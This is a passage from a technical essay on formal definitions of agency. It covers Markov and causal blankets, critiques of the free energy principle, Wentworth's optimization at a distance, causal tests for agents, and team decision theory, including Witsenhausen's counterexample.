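| 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One jump of 96 pixels after 2 seconds | 0 | 99 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click would have hit, but restarting took so long that the new click missed. Restarting worked after the single jump because the balloon then stayed where it was. Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second, while restarting added up to 6 seconds.

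Updating is not a general solution, because it can't help with the trading signal, where the agent has to reconsider whether to buy or sell. The updates were also written for particular tasks, which were small and artificial, and Chen and Wang were testing a controller of their own design. The comparison of Replay with Live is stronger evidence than the controller's success, because it doesn't depend on how the controller works.

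The controller keeps a computation graph in the form of a table, which records the events that each event directly depends on, such as the two screenshots used in a decision. It also records when events happen, because the graph alone isn't enough to predict whether a click will hit the balloon. The graph has the same arrow from screenshot to click whether the click hits or misses. Predicting the result also requires the balloon's speed and the number of seconds between the screenshot and the click.

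## Where the agent ends and what it steers

In Chen and Wang's experiments, the agent was the program that clicked, so nobody had to search for it. Someone who has only a computation graph of a whole world must find the agents in it. The simplest proposal is that an agent is a chunk of the graph whose boundary is a Markov blanket, which means that once an observer knows the values on the boundary, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Wentworth starts from this proposal, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a general theory of living things on a version of it.

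### A boundary needs a history

The proposal fails if the blanket covers only the present moment. Suppose head office tosses a coin each day to set the price at 20 or 25 dollars, and shows the price on a board in the store window. The board is the only link between the store and the street. On Monday, the cashier inside and a passer-by outside both read the price. Early on Tuesday, the board shows a new price that neither has read, but both remember Monday's.

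Let b₀ and b₁ be the prices on the board on the two days, i₁ the price the cashier remembers on Tuesday and e₁ the price the passer-by remembers. An observer who knows only b₁ gives even odds that the passer-by remembers 25. If the observer learns that the cashier remembers 25, the odds become a certainty. *Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, and here

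$$I(i_1; e_1 \mid b_1) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(i_1; e_1 \mid b_0, b_1) = 0.$$

The present boundary doesn't separate the inside from the outside, but the boundary's history does.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, state the restriction in general form. Suppose an agent's present sensory variables S and active variables A separate its internal variables M from the environment E. Then

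$$I(M_t; E_t) \le I(M_t; A_t, S_t),$$

so the inside can share no more information with the world than it shares with its own surface at that moment. This rules out old memories that no current sensation causes and that cause no current action. In the store, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, conclude that there is rarely any reason to expect separation by the present boundary. Under mild assumptions, however, the full history of sensations and actions does separate the two sides.

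A history can also fail if one boundary variable responds to both sides. Suppose a lamp over the door lights up when exactly one of two people, one inside and one outside, has pressed a switch. Anyone who knows the state of the lamp and one switch can work out the other switch's state, so knowing the boundary creates a dependence between the two sides that wasn't there before. It therefore helps to divide a boundary into a part that only the inside controls and a part that only the outside controls.

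The one-moment blanket fails more because of the global clock than because of the idea of a blanket. A global state-update model makes it natural to define a boundary at a single moment, but in a computation graph a boundary can extend across many events. In Wentworth's example, someone closes a box and opens it later. The box's blanket consists of its walls throughout that period, plus the state of its contents at closing and at opening.

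Rosas and colleagues build a boundary from the past directly. Start with any system that has two parts, X and Y, and sort the possible histories of X into groups. Two histories x and x′ belong together if they give the same predictions about Y's next step, whatever Y's own history y has been:

$$p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y) = p(y_{t+1} \mid x', y) \quad \text{for all } y,\ y_{t+1}.$$

The group that X's history falls into is the active variable, and swapping X and Y in the same procedure gives the sensory variable. The two variables together form the *causal blanket*. If the rest of the company responds only to the store's takings, two days with the same takings count as the same action, even if the customers said different things.

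Every two-part system has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabeling, so having one is not evidence of being an agent. A causal blanket can also miss a connection between the parts. Suppose X and Y both take the value of the same new coin toss at each tick. Neither one's past helps predict the other's next value, so the causal blanket is empty, yet the two always match. Rosas and colleagues measure this remaining connection as I(X_{t+1}; Y_{t+1} | past), which is 1 bit here. They note that it may reflect a real joint process or just measurements taken too far apart in time. A more detailed graph would show the coin toss as a separate event with an arrow to each part.

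### Two definitions under one name

Friston's *free energy principle* holds that a system that stays distinct from its surroundings, and settles into a stable statistical pattern, will appear to infer the causes of what it senses. The system's Markov blanket is supposed to explain why. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that the principle's literature defines such a blanket in two ways. One definition concerns influence: internal and external variables never affect each other directly. The other concerns the long-run probabilities p*, and requires that

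$$p^*(e, m \mid s, a) = p^*(e \mid s, a)\; p^*(m \mid s, a).$$

Biehl and colleagues prove that neither definition implies the other. Their counterexamples are linear systems with random noise in continuous time, but two simple cases illustrate the result. If the cashier and the passer-by read the board every day, neither directly affects the other, so the first definition holds. But their memories always agree, and an observer can learn nothing about those memories from the current board, so the second fails. The reverse happens with the two cells that copy each other at every tick, if each copy goes wrong one time in ten. In the long run all four combinations of values are equally likely, so the cells are independent at any given tick, even though each gets its value directly from the other.

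Biehl and colleagues' larger criticism is of the *free energy lemma*, which turns a statement about physical dynamics into one about inference. They show by counterexample that the lemma is false as originally stated, even for systems that satisfy both definitions. They also examine a later version that adds a condition on the dynamics. Combined with the first definition, that condition stops sensory variables from directly affecting internal ones, so the four groups form a chain in the order external, sensory, active, internal. In such a system, an eye could inform the brain only by moving the hand, so it is hard to call the eye a sense organ.

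The critics acknowledge that the flaws don't show that the general idea is hopeless, and that they don't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, a reply to an early version of the critique, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) said that some of its observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. Even if they are right, anyone who claims that an organism has a Markov blanket still has to specify which definition they mean.

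Weakening the definition of a Markov blanket makes blankets much easier to find. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds to critics who argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. It cites work on "soft blankets", which allow some leakage, with a *blanket index* that is zero when there is none. As systems gain dimensions, the probability of finding a soft blanket between subsets approaches 1. This answers the objection to the principle, but it also means that soft blankets can't be used to distinguish agents from other large systems, such as clouds, because nearly every large system has them.

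*Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) traces the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time. This fits the store example. In a graph of single events, a blanket separates whatever the arrows require it to separate. A modeller goes wrong by grouping all the cashier's past and present states as "inside" and expecting the boundary at one moment to give the same guarantee.

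### A boundary with a direction

Andrew Critch builds time and direction into the definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the state of the world at each tick into four parts: the *viscera* V, the *active boundary* A, the *passive boundary* P and the environment E. For an animal, these could be the organs, the muscles, the senses and everything else. Influence should travel outward through A and inward through P. Critch measures violations with two quantities, which he then combines over time:

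$$\text{infiltration: } I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\ E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big), \qquad \text{exfiltration: } I\big(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1};\ V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big).$$

Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next step to someone who already knows everything about the system. Infiltration is zero for the store, because the cashier's next memory depends only on the board and on what the cashier already knows. The shared memory of Monday's price doesn't add to it, since Critch compares one tick with the next and doesn't require the two sides to be independent at a single tick. If someone sneaked in every night and wrote the result of a coin toss in the manager's notebook, infiltration would be 1 bit per night.

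Critch calls something a living system if it also makes decisions that preserve this arrangement. A *decision rule* takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. It describes the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero, because the environment isn't one of its inputs. A system survives, in this sense, as long as some such rule continues to describe it well. A paramecium that opens its membrane to exchange DNA with another may still be following its rule, so Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it.

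Scott Garrabrant, the co-author of *Embedded Agency*, praised the post but objected that some features of a boundary, such as the lamp over the door, seem to belong to both sides or neither. Critch answered that a modeller could measure how much each side controls a feature and assign it to the side with more control. Garrabrant found this too approximate. He also disagreed with describing an agent as something that persists through a sequence of time steps, because he thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about which facts make others irrelevant. Critch uses a global state-update model of the world and says he knowingly left out relativity.

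Critch's measure also differs from the ordinary idea of a robust boundary, because infiltration depends on how probable each history of the world is. If bullets never occur in the model, a paper wall and a steel wall have the same infiltration. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as firing a bullet, rather than observation alone.

### Agents that move

Sam Eisenstat found a simpler obstacle, which is that a Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes, chosen before anyone knows what happens. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a field, and a noise sends it left or right. The low-level graph has nodes for patches of the field at various times. A region that covers only the left-hand path contains the mouse in half the runs and grass in the other half, while a region that covers both paths always contains some grass along with the mouse. So no fixed region contains only the mouse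 in every run. The same problem affects almost anything worth calling an agent, since agents move in response to what they sense.

Wentworth replied that a blanket need not be a set of nodes. It can be any quantity that can be calculated from the world, such as "the temperature of the mouse's skin, wherever the mouse is". This avoids the contradiction, but such a quantity has no fixed place in the graph, so it is no longer clear how to tell which parts of it are inputs and which are outputs. Wentworth accepted that the simplest version of the proposal leaves out something about where the agent is.

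In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) proposes *spatiotemporal patterns*, rather than fixed regions, as candidates for agents. A pattern consists of particular values at a particular set of nodes, at any mixture of places and times. The mouse is a different pattern in a run where it goes left than in one where it goes right. Because a pattern can span many times, there is no need to find objects at each tick and match them with those at the next. Biehl argues that methods that rely on such matching usually fail when two gliders collide, because nothing determines which original glider any later one is. He adds that Friston's account of the living organism, at least in its 2013 form, has the same problem.

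A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes the rest more probable. To check this, divide the pattern x into blocks b and calculate

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_b p(x_b)},$$

which compares the probability of the whole pattern with what it would be if the blocks were independent. The pattern's *complete local integration* is the lowest value over all ways of dividing it, and it has to be positive.

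The store example shows how the measure works and how permissive it is. The pattern "the board showed 25 on Monday, the cashier remembers 25, the passer-by remembers 25" has probability 1/2. Splitting it into three blocks gives log₂(½ ÷ ⅛) = 2 bits, and splitting off any one of the three gives log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. The minimum is 1 bit, so the board and the two memories form an entity. If we add Tuesday's price, which is independent of the rest, the minimum drops to 0 and the larger pattern doesn't qualify.

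Biehl's condition provides a criterion for when nodes at different times belong to the same thing, which the arrows of a graph alone do not. The board and the two memories meet this condition without being an agent, and Biehl says that soap bubbles meet it too. He requires an agent to perceive, act and pursue goals as well, though the thesis doesn't define goals. Checking the condition also takes a lot of computation. A pattern of ten nodes can be divided in 115,975 ways, and Biehl worked out complete examples only for very small systems.

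### Steering something far away

Drawing a line through the graph to separate agent from environment doesn't settle what counts as an action. The obvious rule counts arrows crossing inward as observations and arrows crossing outward as actions, but Wentworth raises three problems with it. Molecules in a person's hair constantly collide with molecules of air, and each collision would be both an observation and an action. People also move the line. A driver may treat the car as part of herself, and someone who loses a limb stops thinking of it as part of his body. The most serious problem is that the rule applies even to a rock, since anyone can draw a line around one, call whatever crosses the line its actions, and claim that the rock wants to do exactly what it does.

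His answer is to count something as an agent only if it steers things far away from itself, which he calls *optimization at a distance*. Two parts of a graph are far apart if many layers of nodes lie between them, each of them a Markov blanket that separates everything before it from everything after it. The distance can be in time as well as space. Someone planning a party today is steering an event many layers away, and a bacterium swimming towards food is steering its own later state.

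If only distant effects matter, the air molecules can be ignored, because almost no information about their individual collisions reaches that far. Wentworth redefines actions as the information from the agent that does reach distant parts of the world, and observations as the information from those parts that reaches the agent. The agent's boundary can then shift by a few layers without changing the actions. Whether the driver's boundary is her skin or the body of the car makes no difference to someone waiting for her in another town.

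### What survives the distance

The argument that little survives comes from Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions. Each player hears only the previous one, so no step can add information about the original. Hence

$$I(M_0; M_1) \ge I(M_0; M_2) \ge I(M_0; M_3) \ge \cdots \ge 0.$$

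A sequence that never rises and never goes below zero approaches a limit. After many steps the sequence is close to that limit, so each further step loses almost none of the remaining information.

The theorem then characterizes perfect transmission. M_{n+1} contains exactly as much information about M₀ as M_n does only if there are functions f and g for which

$$f(M_n) = g(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability 1},$$

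and these functions carry everything that either message reveals about M₀. In the whispering game, the words get scrambled, but if every player keeps the number of words the same, that number reaches the end intact. In a sealed box of gas, the positions of the molecules soon become useless for prediction, while the total energy, the volume and the number of molecules remain. Wentworth suggests that this is why people describe a gas by such quantities.

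Copying is an exception to the apparent need for exact transmission. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, each with a random error of about 1 centimeter, then throws the first away and repeats this with each new string. No single string is reliable, but after ten rounds the average of the 1,024 strings is still off by only about 1 centimeter, because each round's errors mostly cancel. A single line of copies would be off by about 3 centimeters by then, and its error would keep growing. The average changes less with each round, so it becomes an exact constraint only in the limit.

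A commenter's self-described "uncharitable summary" reduced the theorem to two fairly obvious claims: to predict M₀ from M_n, it is enough to keep the probabilities that M_n gives for M₀, and nobody can go on losing information forever. This is roughly right mathematically, though using the limit isn't trivial. The commenter also raised two more serious points. The proof covers information that stabilizes exactly, not information that slowly approaches a limit. The theorem also concerns only one sequence of layers and one original message, so it doesn't show that the same short summary will work for predicting every distant target. Under Wentworth's definition, what counts as an agent's actions may therefore depend on which distant target we choose.

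### Bits of optimization

Wentworth measures steering by how much an agent narrows down what happens. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box, and someone tilts the box so that it must land in one of 4. The number of possibilities has halved twice, which counts as 2 *bits of optimization*. In general, let p be the probabilities with the optimizer and q the *reference*, the probabilities without it. The number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

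$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This number can't increase with distance. Let p_i and q_i be the two distributions over layer i, and assume that the optimizer changes only the first layer, so each layer produces the next by the same rule in both cases. The divergence for a pair of neighboring layers then splits up in two ways. If we start with layer i, we get D(p_i ‖ q_i) plus the divergence of the next layer given this one, which is zero because the rule is the same. If we start with layer i+1, we get D(p_{i+1} ‖ q_{i+1}) plus a term that can't be negative. Both are the same total, so

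$$D(p_{i+1} \,\|\, q_{i+1}) \le D(p_i \,\|\, q_i).$$

For example, an agent sets a switch to 1, and without the agent the switch would be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The setting then passes through a series of channels, each of which flips it with probability 0.1.

| Channels passed | Probability that the value is still 1 | Bits of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
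| 10 | 0.55 | 0.008 |

An agent can slow this loss by sending the same signal along several routes, which is one reason to spread actions over many places.

A reader recognized the result as a version of the second law of thermodynamics from a standard textbook on information theory. The reader also noticed that some arrows between layers in Wentworth's diagram pointed backward. The order matters because the rule would fail if the layers in the example were numbered so that the value after two channels came before the value after one. The bits would then go 1, 0.32, 0.53. Wentworth replied that one can reverse the arrows of a chain and still describe the same probabilities. That is true for a single distribution, but the probabilities for the reversed arrows differ with and without the optimizer. A value of 1 after two channels came from a value of 1 after one channel with probability 0.99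 if the agent set the switch and 0.9 if chance did. Distance therefore has to follow the order of influence in the graph.

Choosing the reference is a harder problem. Another reader imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 on-or-off inputs per second. If the reference is random button-pressing, an hour of play allows at most 36 million bits of optimization. If the reference is instead what happens when the player walks away, the buttons stay off and any other sequence of inputs has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite and the inequality sets no finite limit. Wentworth's inequality holds for every reference but doesn't determine which one to use, so the theory needs a separate account of what would happen without the agent.

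The number of bits also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Starting an enormous fire with one match counts as very few bits if a careless stranger might well have done the same. Wentworth responded to a similar example by saying that the person couldn't also choose which of many possible results would follow, since that would take more bits.

### Testing the proposal

The first objection to optimization at a distance came from Wentworth himself. Working backward from the end, as in dynamic programming, can turn any distant goal into a nearby one. If an agent wants a high value of u(X) for some distant X, we can define

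$$u'(a) = E[\,u(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(a)\,],$$

where do(a) is an intervention that sets the action to a. An agent that maximizes u′ over its own actions behaves exactly like one that maximizes u over X. So distant optimization seems no different from the rock's.

Wentworth replied that the translation works in only one direction. Suppose the marketing editor can choose among three ads, and the distant result is whether the jackets sell out. If each ad gives a different chance of selling out, someone who cares only about the result ranks the ads from highest chance to lowest, or from lowest to highest. Three ads have six possible rankings, so the other four match no preference about the result. With a thousand ads and one yes-or-no result, almost none of the possible rankings match one. But with only two ads, any preference between them matches some preference about selling out, provided the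 ads give different chances of it. Requiring the preference to be about a distant result therefore excludes a useful number of cases only when the agent has many more possible actions than there are distinguishable results.

Distance alone also fails to exclude the rock. If a rock could have been placed on any of 16 floor tiles, its position represents 4 bits today and still represents 4 bits next year, because the rock doesn't move. By this measure, it steers its own future as well as any bacterium does. Wentworth says that his condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that the missing requirement is robustness to changes in the environment. The rock lacks this robustness because it stays on whatever tile someone kicks it onto, whereas a cat returns to its cushion after someone moves it.

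The cat's return depends on a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. A reader pointed out that Wentworth's picture has no long paths from agent to environment to agent and back, and called such paths one of the harder parts of agency. Wentworth agreed, and said it was easy to extend the picture to an agent that both transmits and receives. But the extension affects how we have to count bits. Suppose the agent in the switch example sees the value after the first channel and, if it is wrong, sends another correction that works nine times in ten. The final value is then right with probability 0.99, so the bits rise from 0.53 to 0.92. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't act again after the first layer. To meet that assumption, the first layer has to include every action the agent will take, including responses to later events, so if an agent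 is in constant contact with its surroundings, very little of the world lies beyond its last action.

Another reader described a rock wired to a human, who presses buttons according to the rock's internal state, so that the rock affects distant things. Drawing the boundary around either the rock or the human alone seems wrong, since the human is using the rock and the rock depends on the human. Wentworth answered that the proposal wasn't meant to settle which of several boundaries is the natural one.

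### Changing what actions do

To test whether the rock or the human is the agent, an experimenter can change what the buttons do and see which of the two behaves differently. If the human starts pressing other buttons to get the same result, the human is the agent. If the human goes on obeying the rock whatever happens, neither is steering the result. The rock's internal state doesn't change in either case.

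*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which goes left or right in search of cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse may slip and end up on the side it didn't choose.

Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.8, and the mouse slips and ends up on the other side with probability 0.1. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and going left with probability 0.26. If the floor is so icy that the mouse slips with probability 0.9, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should go left. In contrast, a ball that rolls right because the floor slopes that way will do so wherever the cheese is.

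To represent this in a graph, Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable, which stands for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism for the mouse's direction is its policy. For its new position it is the iciness of the floor, and for getting the cheese it is the rule for where the cheese is. Arrows can connect these mechanism nodes. An arrow from iciness to policy means that changing the iciness changes the policy.

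The same graph shows what the mouse wants. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it would remain even when the variable it starts from no longer affected anything downstream. The arrow from the cheese rule to the policy is terminal, but the arrow from the iciness isn't. When a terminal arrow runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, the first variable is a goal and the second is a decision. One algorithm finds the arrows from experiments, and another uses them to label the decisions and goals.

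This test classifies the rock correctly without needing a distance, a reference distribution or a boundary. But its result depends on when the change happens. A mouse that steps onto ice for the first time, without knowing that it is ice, can't adapt to it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, therefore distinguish changes made before the policy is set from changes made after. They also note that adaptation happens at very different speeds. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. An arrow between mechanisms doesn't show these differences, just as the arrow in Ånestrand's compressed diagram doesn't show the trial and error behind a learned policy.

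How quickly a system adapts matters in borderline cases. If someone replaces a house's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the house is cold, so it fails the test over a single winter. If the experiment lasts long enough for an engineer to rewire the thermostat, its behavior adapts, but then we are probably testing the engineer. MacDermott and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and place a thermostat below a fish and a fish below a human.

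They also define agency relative to the variables in the model. In their example, Mr. Jones turns on a sprinkler to keep his grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he is not an agent in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around the garden. They list separation from the environment by a Markov blanket as one of several dimensions of agency, along with influence, adaptation and self-preservation. The test can identify which variables are decisions only after someone has chosen the variables, and knowing that "left or right" is a decision isn't enough to determine which molecules belong to the mouse.

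### Agents as summaries of models without agents

Wentworth reached a similar criterion two years before Kenton and colleagues. He describes an agent as something that chooses its actions using a model of how they lead to results. Suppose an investor can put in up to a dollar, and the payout depends on the amount. If someone fixes the payout in advance, the investor has no reason to invest and keeps the dollar. In an ordinary causal graph, where the investment is a node with an arrow to the payout, fixing the payout does not change the investment. The two models can make the same predictions about everything that normally happens and differ only in what they predict under interventions.

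The agent's choice depends on the whole model, including the part that describes what comes after the choice. This doesn't create a loop, because the choice depends on the rule for the payout, not on the payout itself.

A mouse, however, consists of cells, and an ordinary causal graph of the cells has no node that responds to the graph it belongs to. Wentworth (2020), in *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models*, says that adding arrows won't produce one. He suggests that a model without agents can have a model with agents as its *abstraction*, a simpler model that gives the same answers as the detailed one to some questions. Those questions have to include some about interventions, since only interventions distinguish the two kinds of model.

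He offers a partial example. Several thermometers measure one temperature with small errors, and a detector lights up if any reading is far from the others. Normally, the readings agree and the detector stays dark. If someone forces one thermometer to show 30 degrees while the others show 20, the detector lights up. The detector performs an ordinary computation on the readings, but it can be described more simply, and almost as accurately, as responding to the causal graph itself, lighting up when the arrow from the temperature to one of the thermometers is missing. This description fails if someone forces the thermometer to show 20 degrees, which also removes the arrow but leaves the detector dark.

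The detector isn't yet an agent, because its light doesn't affect the temperature or the thermometers. Unlike the investor's choice, its response never becomes part of the model it monitors. Wentworth wants a general theory of which detailed models have agents in their abstractions, and which questions we can answer with those abstractions. For example, the mouse-and-cheese graph predicts what the mouse will do if someone moves the cheese, but not if someone damages a nerve in its leg.

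## Decisions made in separate places for one goal

The parts of an agent can pursue one goal even when none of them knows what the others know. In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth imagines that he and some friends want to watch the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. He looks on Netflix while a friend goes through their parents' DVDs. Neither finds the film. The friend then tries Netflix too, not knowing that Wentworth has already looked there.

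The friends aren't obviously making a mistake by searching Netflix twice, because if messages are slow, searching again may be quicker than asking. One person who searched twice after forgetting the first attempt would be making a mistake. A system that added every observation to a central belief would not repeat the search.

A commenter suspected that the friend hadn't considered what Wentworth might be doing. Whether that matters depends on the probabilities. Suppose the friend, having found nothing among the DVDs, thinks the film is on Netflix with probability 0.5 and only on Amazon with probability 0.3. The friend has time for one search, and nobody else will try Amazon. If q is the probability that Wentworth has already searched Netflix, searching it again raises the chance of finding the film by 0.5(1 − q), while searching Amazon raises it by 0.3. Netflix is the better choice only if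 q is below 0.4, so the friend needs to estimate what Wentworth has done as well as where the film is.

### What each decision maximizes

Wentworth derives the general rule in *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*. He starts with a system for which no other set of choices would do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Such a system acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its goals, provided that the range of achievable results is convex, which the system can ensure by choosing randomly between plans. If the goals are to succeed in each of several possible worlds, the weights can be scaled to add up to 1 and treated as probabilities. The system then maximizes expected utility.

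A *decision point* is a node at which the system chooses an action from the information that reaches that node. Let p(X) be the probability of world X, f_i(X) what decision point i sees in that world, and A_i the rule that turns what it sees into an action. The system chooses all the rules to maximize

$$\sum_X p(X)\; u\big(A_1(f_1(X)),\, \ldots,\, A_n(f_n(X)),\, X\big).$$

The argument has five steps:

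1. Take one decision point i and one thing it might see, o, and hold every other choice fixed.
2. The action A_i(o) appears only in the terms for worlds where f_i(X) = o. It can't affect the other terms, so ignore them.
3. The remaining terms add up to P(f_i(X) = o) × E[u | f_i(X) = o].
4. The probability in front is positive and doesn't depend on the action, so the best action is the one that maximizes E[u | f_i(X) = o].
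5. If a set of rules is the best possible, no change to a single action can improve it. Step 4 therefore applies to every decision point and everything it might see.

All the decision points share one probability distribution, but each conditions it only on its own input. No central belief absorbs all the observations.

One of the two assumptions behind step 2 is that no action changes the information available at another decision point. Wentworth relaxes this by letting f_i depend on earlier actions as well as on the world. The proof still works, but the best action now also depends on what each action would reveal at later decision points.

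The other assumption is that an action taken on observing o makes no difference in worlds where the observation at that decision point is different. *Newcomb-like* problems, in which someone acts on a prediction of the agent's choice, violate this assumption. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. On heads, the predictor gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses the agent 10 dollars. But a rule of paying on tails, adopted before the toss, earns ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars on average. Wentworth would handle such cases with *functional decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision rule everywhere the rule matters. The action for tails then appears in the term for heads too, and the agent maximizes the whole sum.

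A reader asked why the argument needs more than one decision. Wentworth answered that almost any behavior at a single decision point fits the formula for some utility function, and that this should stop being true when there are many decisions with different inputs. He added that he had no example to prove it. The claim is false as stated, because any set of rules maximizes expected utility if u is the number of decisions that follow those rules, however many decisions there are. The result can rule out behavior only if something else restricts the utility function, such as Wentworth's requirement that an agent's goal concern something far away.

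### When no single part can improve the result

Economists had studied this situation since the 1950s as *team theory*. A team's members have different information but the same goal. Varaiya's *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (1972) uses the same ingredients as Wentworth: a state of the world, an observation and a decision rule for each member, and one utility function. Varaiya calls a set of rules *person-by-person satisfactory* if no member can raise the team's expected utility by changing only their own rule. Wentworth's conditioning result describes exactly these rules.

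Such rules may still be far from the best. Suppose two members each choose A or B, with these payoffs to the team:

| | Second member chooses A | Second member chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First member chooses A | 1 | 0 |
| First member chooses B | 0 | 2 |

If both choose A, a member who switches alone reduces the payoff from 1 to 0. Each is doing the best they can given the other's choice, but the team gets half of what it could. Wentworth calls such cases local optima.

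Varaiya gives conditions under which the problem can't arise when there are finitely many states. Roughly, the payoff has to be concave, like a hill with one summit, and smooth. Then if changing either decision alone can't raise the payoff, changing both together can't either. Concavity alone isn't enough. If one worker makes left gloves and another makes right gloves, the number of pairs is the smaller of the two totals. This payoff is concave but has a crease, and when neither worker is making anything, neither can produce a pair by starting alone.

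Roy Radner's 1962 paper on team decisions covers a case especially easy to solve. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* summarizes the result this way. If all the random quantities follow bell curves and the cost is quadratic, some optimal rules are linear, meaning each member multiplies what they see by a constant.

For example, two buyers order jackets for one store without talking to each other. Demand differs from its usual level by θ, and each buyer's forecast of θ equals θ plus an error. θ and the two errors are independent, and each has variance 1. The buyers adjust the usual order, and the cost is the squared difference between their total adjustment and θ. A buyer working alone should adjust by half the forecast. If both buyers do that, they overreact, and the expected cost is 1/2.

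Suppose each buyer adjusts by c times their own forecast. A buyer whose forecast is y expects θ to be y/2 and the colleague's adjustment to be cy/2, so the best response is y/2 − cy/2. Setting this equal to cy gives c = 1/3, which lowers the expected cost to 1/3. Someone who saw both forecasts would make the same total adjustment, so in this case the buyers lose nothing by deciding separately.

### A game that separate parts can't always win

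Separation is costly in the referee's game from the discussion of Bell's inequality. If the players see the random bits x₁ and x₂ and reply with a₁ and a₂, they win when

$$a_1 \oplus a_2 = x_1 \wedge x_2,$$

where ⊕ is 1 when the two bits differ and ∧ is 1 when both are 1. A central agent who sees both questions always wins, for example by setting a₁ to 0 and a₂ to x₁ ∧ x₂.

Separate players win at most three times in four, even if they share random numbers. They could follow 16 pairs of rules. With eight of these they win in three of the four cases, and with the rest they win in only one.

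The players can win three quarters of the time if both always reply 0. The conditioning result holds here, since a player who sees 0 should reply 0, and one who sees 1 has an even chance of winning with either reply. So either player can start replying 1 to a 1 without lowering the team's chances. If both do, they win only when both questions are 0, and their chance falls to a quarter. Each player's calculation is correct only if the other keeps replying 0.

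Entangled particles raise the limit. Suppose the players share a pair of photons whose measured polarizations match with probability cos²(d), where d is the angle between their two filters. One player sets the filter at 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, and the other sets it at 22.5° for question 0 and −22.5° for question 1. The angle between the filters is 22.5° in the three cases where the replies should match and 67.5° in the case where they should differ. The players therefore win with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 85 percent, whatever the questions are, even though they still can't send each other a message.

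If one player could send the other an ordinary one-bit message, they would win every time. A model in which every decision draws on the whole state assumes that the players can always send such messages.

### When an action is also a message

In the referee's game, neither player can affect what the other sees. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which one of them can. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, give its standard form. A number X₀ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. One controller sees X₀ exactly and shifts it to X₁. Another controller sees Y, which is X₁ plus noise with variance 1, and subtracts an estimate U₂ from X₁. The team's expected cost is

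$$k^2\, E\big[(X_1 - X_0)^2\big] + E\big[(X_1 - U_2)^2\big].$$

One controller sees the number well but is penalized for moving it, while the other can move it without penalty but sees it poorly. As in Radner's case, all the random quantities are normally distributed and the total penalty is quadratic, so many people would have expected the best rules to be linear.

They aren't. With σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the costs are:

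| What the first controller does | Cost of shifting | Cost of the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the number alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Moves it to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiplies it by 0.958, the best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Moves it to 5 if positive and to −5 if negative | 0.404 | almost 0 | 0.404 |

Under the last rule, X₁ can have only two values, and they are ten standard deviations of noise apart, so if the second controller reads 4.2, the true value is almost certainly 5. By shifting the number, the first controller also signals its value to the second.

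With the best linear pair, again, neither controller can improve the result alone. If one controller's rule is linear, the other's best response is also linear. To get from 0.960 to 0.404, both have to change their rules together.

For some costs and noise levels, the advantage is much larger. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) shows that in versions of the problem with bounded noise or an adversary, rules that round to a few values beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. The title refers to John Doyle's question about whether the example was realistic. He doubted it partly because real controllers can often communicate through a separate channel instead of through the system they control. Grover and Sahai argue that the main difficulty remains even with such a channel.

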